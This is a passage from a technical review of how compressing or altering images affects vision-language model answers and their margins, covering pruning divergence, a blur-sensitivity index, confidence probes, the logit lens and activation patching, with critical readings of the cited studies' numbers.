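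The method guarantees that, for a new image drawn from the same source as the calibration images, the expected share of questions on which the cascade and the full model disagree is at most ε. Accuracy can't change unless an answer changes, so the expected loss of accuracy is also at most ε. Because the guarantee is an average, the share may be much higher for a particular image. The guarantee doesn't cover images of a different kind, and it doesn't limit the full model's own errors.

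The cascade also does not preserve support, since an answer whose margin falls from 5 to 1.5 still counts as full agreement. But the threshold does set a minimum margin for answers accepted at the first stage. In a timed run with τ at 0.735, each of these answers led the other answer by at least 1.02 units. The cascade sent 17.5% of the 9,000 POPE questions to the second stage, differed from the full model on 1.4%, and finished them all in 207 seconds instead of 477.

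The savings depend on how well confidence separates unchanged answers from changed ones. With coverage selection, confidence had an AUROC of 0.921 on POPE, and the cascade used 36% as many input tokens as the full model at an ε of 2%. With FastV, the AUROC was 0.667, and the cascade used 105% as many tokens as the full model because it had to answer so many questions twice. On GQA, the cascade used 80% even with coverage selection.

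### Changed answers that cancel out

Like quantization, pruning changes more answers than one would guess from the accuracy figures. In *Does Acceleration Cause Hidden Instability in Vision Language Models?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) counted the changed answers for five methods of reducing tokens and three of quantizing weights. Their divergence ratio is the share of all questions on which the accelerated model's answer differs from the original model's. Their negative divergence ratio is the share of all questions on which the answer changed from right to wrong.

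These are the token-reduction results for LLaVA-1.5 on GQA and VQAv2, with no added disturbance to the images or questions. "Drop" is the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Method | GQA drop | Divergence | Negative divergence | VQAv2 drop | Divergence | Negative divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | 1.83 | 10.85% | 4.41% | 0.78 | 7.88% | 2.17% |
| PyramidDrop | 1.87 | 11.34% | 4.72% | 0.71 | 8.97% | 2.29% |
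| HiRED | 0.69 | 13.26% | 4.47% | 0.12 | 14.72% | 3.50% |
| SparseVLM | 2.54 | 13.97% | 5.81% | 1.38 | 12.10% | 3.33% |
| VisionZip | 2.78 | 14.46% | 6.15% | 1.71 | 13.10% | 3.64% |

Between 7.9% and 14.7% of the answers changed, while accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points. FastV did much better here than in the POPE table because it kept half of the tokens.

With HiRED, 4.47% of the answers on GQA went from right to wrong, but accuracy fell by only 0.69 points, so about 3.78% must have gone from wrong to right. On 12,578 questions, that is roughly 562 answers lost and 475 gained. The remaining changed answers, 5% of the total, went from one wrong answer to another. The same subtraction would be only approximate on VQAv2, where answers can earn partial credit and some of the changed answers may be acceptable alternatives.

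Blurring or otherwise disturbing the images raised the divergence ratio for all five methods on both benchmarks. But the negative ratio sometimes fell. For VisionZip on GQA, it went from 6.15% to 5.55%, perhaps because the model started with fewer correct answers to lose on the disturbed images.

Discarding tokens can correct more answers than it makes wrong. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, CDPruner, keeping 64 image tokens, changed 5.4% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers on POPE and raised accuracy by one percentage point. POPE's questions are yes/no, so every changed answer switched between right and wrong: 3.2% of all answers became right and 2.2% became wrong.

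In *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that when Qwen3-VL-8B kept a fifth of the image tokens, 8.85% of its answers changed from correct to wrong and 7.76% from wrong to correct. They also examined the answers that LLaVA-1.5 newly got right in all five of their random prunings. The model also got about 45% of these right with no image when the pruning kept 196 tokens, and 76% when it kept 16. Many of the gains may therefore be lucky guesses from the question's wording rather than a sign that the model sees better, though the overlap alone doesn't prove it.

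They recommend scoring a method by the share of the original model's correct answers that it preserves. With 64 tokens on LLaVA-1.5, SparseVLM preserves 93.3% and CDPruner 89.3%, but CDPruner has the higher accuracy relative to the original model, at 96.9% compared with SparseVLM's 88.1%. Newly correct answers can't fully explain this reversal, because they can only raise relative accuracy above the preserved share, and SparseVLM's is below it. The two measures probably also differ in how they score the answers.

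The divergence ratio and the preserved share don't measure weakened support, and neither does the count of 265 flips under quantization. The 85% to 92% of answers that stayed the same in Sun and colleagues' tests could have lost support, gained support or had the same support as before.

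## The relevant region is blurred and the output barely moves

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, compared a model's next-token distribution before and after blurring the part of the image that the question was about. The distribution hardly changed on 40% to 97% of the questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. The apparent conflict with Lan and colleagues, who found that a black mask over the object lowered most margins, may come from Zhang's measure. It responds weakly when a confident answer becomes less confident, so the questions classed as insensitive could include many that lost support.

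### How the index works

Zhang tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Idefics3-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B on four benchmarks. Three test perception: POPE, MMVP (pairs of visibly different images that CLIP encodes almost identically) and HallusionBench (charts, diagrams and visual illusions). The fourth, MMStar, has multiple-choice questions, some requiring mathematical or scientific reasoning.

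For the perceptual benchmarks, a parser extracts the main noun phrase from the question, such as "spoon" from "Is there a spoon in the image?" Grounding DINO and a segmentation model then produce a mask of the matching region, as they did for Lan and colleagues. The region inside the mask then gets a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 20 pixels. If the detector finds no box, the whole image is blurred instead. The model sees the same question with the original and the blurred image, and the Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) is

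VSI = KL(p ‖ q) = sum over tokens of p(token) × log[p(token) / q(token)]

where p is the next-token distribution for the original image and q the one for the blurred image. In practice the sum covers only the 50 most probable tokens.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average extra surprise from expecting tokens to appear with the probabilities in q when they really appear with the probabilities in p. The surprise at a token is minus the logarithm of its expected probability. *PRPO* (2026), a paper on training VLMs, describes the divergence similarly. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

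The Kullback–Leibler divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. For a yes/no question, a margin that falls from 5 to 3 gives a divergence of 0.028, while one that rises from 3 to 5 gives 0.053. Some researchers prefer the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence, which *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) uses to compare outputs with and without the image.

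### How often the output stayed nearly the same

Zhang calls a question insensitive if its VSI is below 0.05. The share of insensitive questions was usually highest on HallusionBench and lowest on POPE, where it averaged 42% over the six models. The larger Qwen2.5-VL model had no fewer insensitive questions than the smaller one. The VSI values have no natural gap at 0.05 or anywhere else, so the exact share depends on the cutoff.

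For Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang also tried other alterations on 200 questions from POPE and MMVP.

| Alteration | Median VSI | Below 0.01 | Below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant region blurred | 0.09 | 24.5% | 41.5% |
| Patch occluded | 0.09 | 21.0% | 42.0% |
| Whole image blurred | 2.78 | 1.5% | 6.0% |

Blurring the whole image nearly always changed the output, usually by a lot. If an answer starts with almost all of the probability, a divergence of 2.78 leaves it with about 6%. The model clearly responds to the image as a whole but is insensitive to blurring the relevant region.

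Answers can still stay the same when the whole image is blurred. Zhou and colleagues found that, averaged over twelve benchmarks, 45% to 58% of answers under their strongest blur matched the originals. Some of these answers had changed at a weaker blur and changed back, and only 29% to 48% stayed the same throughout. The models and benchmarks differ from Zhang's, but the two results suggest that the distribution often changes substantially without changing the answer.

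POPE may account for many of the insensitive questions. When a question asks about an absent object, there is no relevant region to blur, yet the detector returned a box on more than 97% of the POPE questions. If Zhang's sample has the usual balance of "yes" and "no" questions, the detector must have drawn boxes around something else on nearly all of the "no" questions. If the question asks about an absent spoon and the detector boxes a bowl, blurring the bowl should not change the model's answer. The paper doesn't report separate figures for present and absent objects, which would show how much this matters.

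Faulty generated answers are another reason for doubt. Qwen2.5-VL-7B endlessly repeated a meaningless token on 333 of 500 POPE questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so on 141. Zhang excludes these questions when computing accuracy but includes them when computing the insensitive shares. If the repeated token already dominated the distribution that VSI measures, a low value on these questions would be weak evidence about how the model uses the image.

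### The same questions in different models

The same questions tended to be insensitive across models. Zhang ranked the questions by VSI in each model and compared the rankings for all 15 pairs of models. The average rank correlation was 0.40, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. It was 0.55 on POPE, 0.34 on MMVP and 0.32 on HallusionBench. Pairs from the same family averaged 0.51 and other pairs 0.37. Zhang also tested four pairs by shuffling the questions 100,000 times and found that chance could not plausibly explain their agreement.

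Zhang concludes that insensitivity is a property of the samples, not of any individual model, and suggests that similar pretraining of the vision encoders leads models to ignore the same content. A simpler explanation is that every model received the same blurred images. If the mask covered only a few pixels or missed the object, VSI would be low in all six models. It would also be low in all six for POPE questions whose correct answer is "no", which might be why the agreement was strongest on that benchmark. One could test this by comparing the correlations among questions with similar mask sizes and the same correct answer.

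### Converting the index into a margin

The margin and the KL divergence use different scales. Take a yes/no question on which the margin falls from 5 to 3. The probability of the correct answer falls from 0.9933 to 0.9526, so

KL = 0.9933 × log(0.9933 / 0.9526) + 0.0067 × log(0.0067 / 0.0474) = 0.0416 − 0.0131 ≈ 0.03

The odds of the correct answer have dropped from 148:1 to 20:1, but VSI still classes the question as insensitive. The divergence is small because it weights each change by the original probability. The wrong answer is now seven times as probable, but its original probability was below 1%, so the change adds little to the sum.

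The next table shows how far a margin can fall before the divergence reaches 0.05, again assuming only two possible answers.

| Margin before | Margin at the cutoff | Loss of margin | Probability before | Probability at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 0.9997 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.993 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.953 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.731 | 0.58 |

The more confident the original answer, the more its margin can shrink without crossing the cutoff. Even under the stricter cutoff of 0.01, a margin of 5 could fall to about 3.6.

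The change between the medians in Lan and colleagues' masking experiment is close to Zhang's cutoff. The median margin was 5.13 on the original images and 2.44 under the black mask. A question whose margin moved between these two values would have a VSI of 0.06. If the margin had fallen slightly less, the question would be insensitive by Zhang's definition, although Lan and colleagues rightly count a fall of about this size as a substantial loss of support. The two findings may therefore partly reflect the same behavior measured on different scales.

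The two measurements can't be matched exactly, because their medians need not belong to the same question and Lan and colleagues used only objects that were present. Blur also removes less than a black mask does, because a blurred orange chair is still an orange patch about the size of a chair. But this difference may not matter much, since occluding a patch instead of blurring the region left the insensitive share at 42%. A direct comparison would need the margin and the divergence from the same runs, and neither paper reports both.

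A low VSI also doesn't show that support fell. The index doesn't account for the direction of the change or which answer is correct, so support may have risen, fallen or hardly changed on an insensitive question. A high VSI doesn't have to mean a smaller margin either. In the earlier example where "yes" fell from 0.90 to 0.60 and "no" from 0.045 to 0.03, the margin didn't change, but the divergence is at least 0.28.

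### What the vision encoder registers

A blur might leave the output unchanged because the vision encoder did not detect it. To check, Zhang took the 83 of 200 questions on which Qwen3-VL was insensitive and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal vectors, on each model's own encoder. The probe had to tell whether a vector came from the original or the blurred version of an image. Both versions of each image went into the same set, training or test, so no test image appeared in training. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

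| Model | Probe accuracy, insensitive | Probe accuracy, sensitive | Top token changed, insensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.73 | 0.89 | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.76 | 0.89 | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 8.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.72 | 0.86 | 6.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.79 | 0.91 | 10.8% |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.75 | 0.88 | 8.4% |

The encoders registered the blur on many of these images, but the most probable token changed on only two to nine of the 83 questions. Zhang subtracts the share of questions where the token changed from the share where the encoder registered the blur, and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71 in every model. Zhang interprets this as a routing failure, in which the information is present in the encoder but doesn't reach the output.

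The gap makes this result look stronger than it is. A useless probe would score 0.50, so with these change rates the gap would exceed 0.39 even if the encoder registered nothing. For Qwen3-VL, the low rate of changed tokens also follows largely from how Zhang chose the questions. With two possible answers and a VSI below 0.05, the answer can change only if its original margin was below about 0.65. This circularity doesn't affect the other five models, because Zhang selected the questions using Qwen3-VL, but those models may therefore be sensitive to the blur on some of the 83 questions.

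The probe can detect the blur from a smooth area in an otherwise sharp photograph, whether or not the object is still recognizable. If the model can still recognize the blurred shape as a dog, "yes" is the right answer and no information has been lost on the way to the output. The probes also did better on the sensitive questions, at 0.86 to 0.91, which suggests that the blur changed the encoder's vectors less on the insensitive ones. Some of the insensitivity could therefore come from a weaker disturbance, although Zhang argues that the probe accuracies rule out a blur too weak to matter.

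A better test would use the probe to detect whether the object is there, in images with and without it. If the probe's output changed and the model's answer did not, that would be direct evidence of lost information. Zhang also notes that altering only the image can't locate the failure inside the language decoder.

### Whether a low index reveals wrong answers

An answer that doesn't depend on the relevant part of the image should be less reliable, so VSI might help find errors. Zhang compared VSI with softmax confidence, the probability of the most likely token. The AUROC figures in the table show how well a low value of each measure identifies wrong answers. "Both" is the sum of the standardized VSI values for region blur and whole-image blur.

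| Model and benchmark | Softmax confidence | VSI, region | VSI, whole image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, POPE | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, POPE | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, POPE | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, POPE | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMVP | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, HallusionBench | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

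Softmax confidence was the best signal in 10 of the 18 pairs of model and perceptual benchmark, including all three pairs for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and all three for Idefics3. VSI alone was best in one pair. In the other seven, the best signal was a combination that included VSI, and four of those combinations also included softmax confidence. Zhang picked the winner for each pair after trying several signals on the same questions, so the winners' advantage would probably shrink on new data.

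With region blur, VSI had an AUROC below 0.5 in nine of the 18 combinations, which means that insensitive answers were slightly more likely to be correct. This may be because, by the arithmetic above, confident answers get a low VSI even when their margins fall a lot, and confident answers are more often right in a model whose confidence is informative. A low VSI would then be a sign of both high confidence, which makes a correct answer more likely, and neglected evidence, which makes one less likely.

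The relation between VSI and errors also varied between benchmarks within a single model. On POPE, Qwen3-VL got 10.5% of the questions wrong in the fifth with the lowest VSI and none in the fifth with the highest. On MMVP, the rates were 15% and 25%. Zhang suggests that the details this model responds to most on MMVP are also the hardest for it.

VSI did best on MMStar, where Zhang blurred the whole image because the detector is unreliable on diagrams and charts. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, it had an AUROC of 0.85 on math (34 questions) and 0.87 on science (46 questions), the two highest results among 36 combinations of model and category. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, its AUROC on math was 0.29. Over all categories, the AUROCs for the six models ranged from 0.54 to 0.69. Zhang gives no softmax figures for comparison.

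VSI may be most useful for errors that softmax confidence can't detect. Zhang found 11 questions in the three perceptual benchmarks that Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5 all answered wrongly with high confidence, and these answers were also among each model's least sensitive. In the six examples shown, every model's confidence was above 0.99 and its VSI was below 0.01. Some of the errors were denials that clearly visible objects were present. A system that flagged only low-confidence answers would have missed these errors, but one that flagged every insensitive answer would also have flagged many correct ones.

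### Training a probe on blacked-out images

Computing VSI requires running the model twice for every question. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) introduces blind-image contrastive ranking (BICR), which uses the second run only during training. BICR trains a small neural network to predict whether a VLM's answer will be correct, and leaves the VLM unchanged.

For each training question, they run the VLM once with the real image and once with a solid black image of the same size. Both times they save the last layer's hidden state at the final token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. The small network, again called a probe, turns each state into a confidence between 0 and 1. Its training minimizes

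loss = cross-entropy + β × Brier score + λ × ranking penalty

The first two terms compare the confidence for the real image with whether the answer was correct. The ranking penalty compares the two images:

ranking penalty = average of max(0, γ − (c_real − c_black)) over the correctly answered questions

Here c_real and c_black are the two confidences, and γ is the smallest difference between them that avoids a penalty. Suppose γ is 0.2 and the probe gives a correct answer 0.9 with the real image and 0.8 with the black one. The difference is 0.1 short of γ, so the penalty is 0.1. If c_real stays at 0.9, the penalty reaches zero once c_black falls to 0.7. The penalty applies only to correct answers because there is no reason to expect either confidence to be higher for wrong ones. After training, the probe needs only the state from the real image.

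Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained the probe on 20,000 GQA questions and tested it on GQA and six other datasets, including POPE, medical images and financial charts. Averaged over five VLMs, its AUROC was 78.6% and its calibration error was 7.1%. A probe of the same design trained with cross-entropy alone had an AUROC of 76.6% and a calibration error of 9.3%, so the blacked-out images seem to help modestly. Removing only the ranking penalty lowered AUROC by 3.3 points. Black images also worked better for training than white images, noise, shuffled pixels or blurred copies of the original.

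The ranking penalty assumes that confidence in an answer should be lower when the image is black, which isn't always true. If the question is "Is there a dog?" and the correct answer is "no", a black image supports that answer too, yet the penalty still lowers the confidence. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe the difference between the two hidden states as a proxy for the use of visual evidence, not a direct measurement of it. BICR also requires access to the hidden states, which providers of closed models don't usually give. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compare BICR with seven methods, but not with the plain probability of the model's answer, which did best in most of Zhang's comparisons.

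## How support for an answer builds up across the layers

The experiments so far changed the image, the weights or the tokens and compared the outputs. They can show that a correct answer lost support, but not where in the model the loss occurred. To find out, researchers estimate the margin at each layer or check whether the internal states contain the visual evidence. Neither method tests what causes the loss, so researchers also overwrite part of a state and measure how the final margin changes.

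### Reading the margin at a middle layer

Each decoder layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the hidden state, so the final state is a sum of contributions from all the layers. The margin is also such a sum, apart from the rescaling before the output. A block that adds a vector v to the state adds roughly (w_correct − w_rival) · v to the margin.

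The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies the model's output step early. It rescales the hidden state h at layer ℓ as the model would after its last layer and multiplies the result by the output matrix W, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

z_ℓ = W · norm(h_ℓ)

margin_ℓ = z_ℓ(correct token) − highest z_ℓ of any other token

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula. The rival can be any token in the vocabulary, so the margin may be negative even when "yes" is well ahead of "no".

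The method can miss evidence in earlier layers because training requires only the last layer's state to work with the output matrix. A middle layer may represent the chair in a direction that later layers turn into "yes" but that has little effect when multiplied by the output matrix. The lens would then give a margin near zero despite that evidence. A variant called the tuned lens learns a separate translation for each layer to reduce this problem, but Mann and colleagues use the plain version.

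A large margin in a middle layer can be misleading too. When asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, the 18-layer model PaliGemma wrongly answered "no". At layer 14, the lens put "no" ahead by 9.57 units, or about 14,000 to 1, but the model's final probability for "no" was only 0.546. We therefore can't treat a lens margin as the confidence the model would have had if it had stopped at that layer.

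### When the correct answer pulls ahead

Mann and colleagues applied the lens to three VLMs on the adversarial POPE questions, with unaltered images. Layers are numbered from 0. The "peak" is their visual-integration peak, which for LLaVA is the layer where right and wrong answers are furthest apart. The AUROC is for the lens margin.

| Model | Layers | Peak | Largest average margin | MLP share at the peak | AUROC |
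|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 24 | 9.20 (layer 31) | 82.1% | 0.72 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 18 | 14 | 10.85 (layer 14) | 47.6% | 0.70 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | 27 | 8.40 (layer 27) | 68.2% | 0.63 |

In LLaVA, the correct token gains little through layer 16. According to the main text, it starts to emerge around layer 21, and the gap between right and wrong answers is widest at layer 24. But the appendix describes layers 21 to 28 as lowering the margin, with changes of −0.85 to −2.27, before layers 30 and 31 raise it sharply. These accounts can both be true if the margin falls more on wrong answers than on right ones, but the title of a figure in the same paper describes steady growth. The claim that most of LLaVA's margin appears late is therefore better supported than any particular layer number.

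The size of the margin is also doubtful. At layer 31, LLaVA's last, the lens should give the model's actual output margin. Tan and colleagues found that the same model's chosen answer led by an average of only 3.2 units on POPE. The correct answer's margin can't exceed the chosen answer's lead on any question, so an average of 9.20 would require very different prompts or questions, or an error in one of the measurements.

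The margin's formula uses the correct answer, so someone who doesn't know that answer couldn't use the margin to detect errors. At the last layer, the margin is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong, so its AUROC should be 1 by definition, unless the model writes a variant such as "yes" for "Yes". A value of 0.72 at an earlier layer would mean that the outcome is partly settled by then. The paper links these figures to the peak, but Qwen2-VL's peak is its last layer, where an AUROC of 0.63 is far too low.

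Mann and colleagues compare the sizes of the vectors that the MLP and attention blocks add to the hidden state, but they interpret the resulting MLP shares as shares of the margin's growth. As with the drift under shifted images, a large change to the hidden state may add little to the margin if it points in the wrong direction. Taking the inner product of each block's output with w_correct − w_rival would measure the block's contribution directly. In the appendix, they also attribute 72% of the change in LLaVA's layers 21 to 28 to attention, which is hard to reconcile with an MLP share of 82.1% at layer 24.

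### Switching off neurons

To find the neurons (individual entries of the hidden state) that matter most, Mann and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from their values whether an answer was correct, with a penalty that made it rely on only a few neurons. They then ablated (switched off) the neurons it weighted most.

| Model | Ablation in one layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
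| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5 selected neurons | 54.5% | 52.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5 random neurons | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 10 selected neurons | 97.0% | 96.3% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 1,000 random neurons (49%) | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 10 selected neurons | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2,000 random neurons (56%) | 55.0% | 57.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | whole MLP block bypassed | 55.0% | 60.0% |

The paper concludes that LLaVA relies on a small, fragile group of neurons late in the network, while the other two models spread the same information widely. The LLaVA result rests on four of 200 answers. On object-identification questions, accuracy fell from 100% to 91.7%, or one answer in twelve, so this subset is probably small too. If these were yes/no questions, Qwen2-VL had little accuracy to lose, since 55% is close to guessing.

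More importantly for our question, these experiments measured accuracy rather than margins. Switching off half of a layer's neurons could have halved every margin in PaliGemma while changing only one answer in a hundred, so the ablations can't show that support for the unchanged answers survived.

### Attention on the right place behind a wrong answer

Mann and colleagues found no significant correlation between two measures of an attention map's shape and whether the answer was correct, although people often treat a sharply focused map as a sign that an answer is trustworthy. Over 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for spatial entropy, which is low when attention falls on few patches and high when it is spread out. It was 0.001 for the number of separate areas that receive the strongest attention.

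Accuracy still depends on the image patches the model attends to. Covering the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma, although there is no figure for covering other patches. Attention also carries some information about correctness. A network trained on LLaVA's complete attention maps from all 32 layers predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.956 for a classifier trained on the hidden state of the best layer.

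The shape of an attention map doesn't show whether attention falls on the relevant object. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked this using questions for which people had marked the part of the image containing the answer, such as a line on a receipt. In the early layers, the models attended mainly to the question. In deeper layers, roughly 16 to 26 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention concentrated on small regions that often matched the marked evidence. These layers gave the evidence more attention than the rest of the image even when the answer was wrong.

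Liu and colleagues then used the attention maps to edit the images. Using about 100 examples, they picked the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the marked regions. For each new question, they averaged the attention of those layers, darkened the parts of the image that received little of it, and asked the model the question again. Across eight models, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points.

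This average is weaker evidence than it appears that the models were already attending to the right part of the image. Liu and colleagues couldn't reliably extract attention from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL models, so they used maps from Qwen2.5-VL instead. The largest gain, 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, therefore came from another model's attention. The four Qwen and Gemma models gained 5.5 points on average. Even in those models, attending to a line of small print doesn't mean that the model has read it correctly.

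### Evidence the model contains but does not use

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tested whether image tokens encode the correct visual attribute. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the color, material or shape of objects in photographs, then applied the logit lens to the image tokens inside the object's bounding box. For a yellow car, they ranked the vocabulary at each token and calculated the share of other color words that ranked below "yellow". This method uses only ranks, so it doesn't assume that the size of lens margins is meaningful. A small classifier combined the results from all layers to decide whether the correct color was present, and a second classifier judged whether the tokens represented the object itself.

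The image tokens come before the question in the sequence and can't receive information from it, so any evidence the classifiers find in them comes from the image. The best combination of classifiers had an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. As the researchers added noise to the object, the share of LLaVA's original errors in which the classifiers detected the evidence fell, as expected, from 86.5% to 10.4%, while LLaVA's error rate rose from 39.2% to 74.7%.

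The evidence was detectable in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Some of these detections must be false, so Veikherman and colleagues calculated a lower bound from the images with 30% noise:

share of errors with evidence ≥ 1 − (share with none detected) / (share with none detected after adding noise)

For LLaVA, the numerator is 0.156, and the published bound of 77.5% implies a denominator of about 0.69. If the classifiers report "no evidence" at least about 69% of the time when the evidence is missing, then it is missing in at most 0.156/0.69, or about 22.5%, of the errors and present in at least 77.5%. The corresponding lower bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

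Calling the evidence "present" is generous, because the classifiers are given the object's location and the words to compare, while the model has to find the object and choose the word itself. To test whether the model could use the evidence, Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention of every text token to the object's image tokens. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the classifiers had detected the evidence and 12% of the others. Errors with detected evidence were therefore easier to correct, but most of them remained.

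Both studies examine wrong answers, whereas weakened support concerns correct ones, but they show that strong visual evidence inside a model does not always produce strong support at the output. When the margin shrinks but the answer stays the same, the evidence may have weakened, or the model may be using it less. Running the same classifiers on correct answers before and after masking could help distinguish the two.

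### Image tokens that grow alike

Lan and colleagues suggest that the cause may lie earlier, in the vision encoder. They divided the grid of image tokens into 16 blocks and compared the tokens' vectors at each encoder layer. In early layers, tokens from the same block were more similar than tokens from different blocks. This difference shrank in deeper layers and had nearly disappeared by layer 23. When they grouped the tokens into 16 clusters by similarity, the clusters matched regions of the image best around layer 7 and less well afterward.

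They also measured effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the tokens use. It is computed from the singular values σ of the matrix of tokens, scaled to add up to 1:

effective rank = exp(−sum of σ_j × log σ_j)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one is 0.97 and the other three are 0.01 each, the effective rank is 1.2. The effective rank in the encoder stayed high through the first 12 layers and then dropped sharply.

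If the tokens for a chair and for the floor become nearly the same, it may be harder for later layers to use information about the chair in particular. That would fit the finding that margins stayed well above the level for a plain black picture after the chair was masked. Lan and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation. They observed both patterns but did not change the similarity of the tokens to test whether the margin changed too.

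Token vectors can have high cosine similarity without losing the differences between them. Suppose every token is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and its own vector of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. Any two tokens then have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99, and the effective rank is low because the shared part dominates. Subtracting the average token would recover the differences almost completely.

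Other results suggest that the tokens stay distinct in practice. Tan and colleagues corrected many answers by restoring a few of an object's pruned tokens, Veikherman and colleagues could read an object's color from its own tokens, and Zhang's encoder probes usually detected a blurred region. The encoder may still lose finer detail, but enough information about individual objects reaches the decoder to determine many answers.

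### Why interventions are scored by logit difference

Activation patching, in which researchers overwrite activations from one run with those from another, can test such explanations. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure in three runs. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but takes the output of one component from the clean run. The effect is

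restored share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" in that run. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean result. Saha and colleagues' Prior Reversion Score for compressed models has the same form.

Zhang and Nanda compared logit difference with probability and KL divergence. They recommend logit difference, partly because it is unaffected by components that raise both answers' logits equally, and partly because probability can miss components that work against the correct answer. In one test on GPT-2, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Using probability, they found only one of the two attention heads (separate units within an attention block) known to work against the correct name. Using logit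 difference, they found both.

Heimersheim and Nanda argue against accuracy as a metric because many components usually contribute to an answer, but accuracy credits only the one that happens to change the top answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) likewise prefers logit difference to the share of predictions that a patch flips. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) reports both whether the correct option becomes the top answer and how far its logit moves relative to the average option. *For What Reason?* (2026) still uses logit difference, comparing the logits of "able" and "unable".

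In text models, support for an answer can weaken without changing the answer. When researchers disable an attention head, other heads sometimes make up for part of its contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backups replaced about 70% of what was lost. If the original head had added 3 units to the margin, the margin would fall by only 0.9, and a confident answer would stay the same. This doesn't establish whether the same thing happens when a VLM loses part of an image.

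### Locating the loss behind an unchanged answer

Because accuracy doesn't change when support weakens, a patching experiment would have to measure the margin:

1. Select questions that the model answers correctly for both the original and the altered image, but with a clearly smaller margin for the altered one. Suppose the margins are 5.0 and 2.4.
2. Run the altered image again, replacing the hidden states of some tokens at one layer with those from the original run. If the margin rises to 4.5, the patch has restored 2.1 of the 2.6 lost units, or 81%.
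3. Repeat this for the object's image tokens, the other image tokens, the question tokens and the last token, at every layer.
4. Reverse the direction by inserting states from the altered run into the original one, and measure how much of the loss reappears.

The two directions test different things. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a result that requires both A and B. Restoring A alone does nothing while B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one in the clean run damages the result. If either A or B is enough, restoring one recovers the result, and corrupting only one does nothing.

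The question is the same in both runs, so at the decoder's first layer the whole difference is in the image tokens. By the last layer, the difference must have reached the token from which the model produces its answer. The loss enters the answer at the layers where the patching effect moves from the image tokens to that token, and patching these layers' attention and MLP blocks separately would show which blocks are responsible. Because the experiment measures the margin only at the model's real output, it doesn't require middle layers to represent information the same way the output layer does.

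Patching inside the vision encoder would also test Lan and colleagues' explanation. If mixing between tokens matters, restoring only the patches that cover the object in an early encoder layer should recover much of the margin. Restoring them in a late layer should recover less, because information about the object has spread to other tokens by then.

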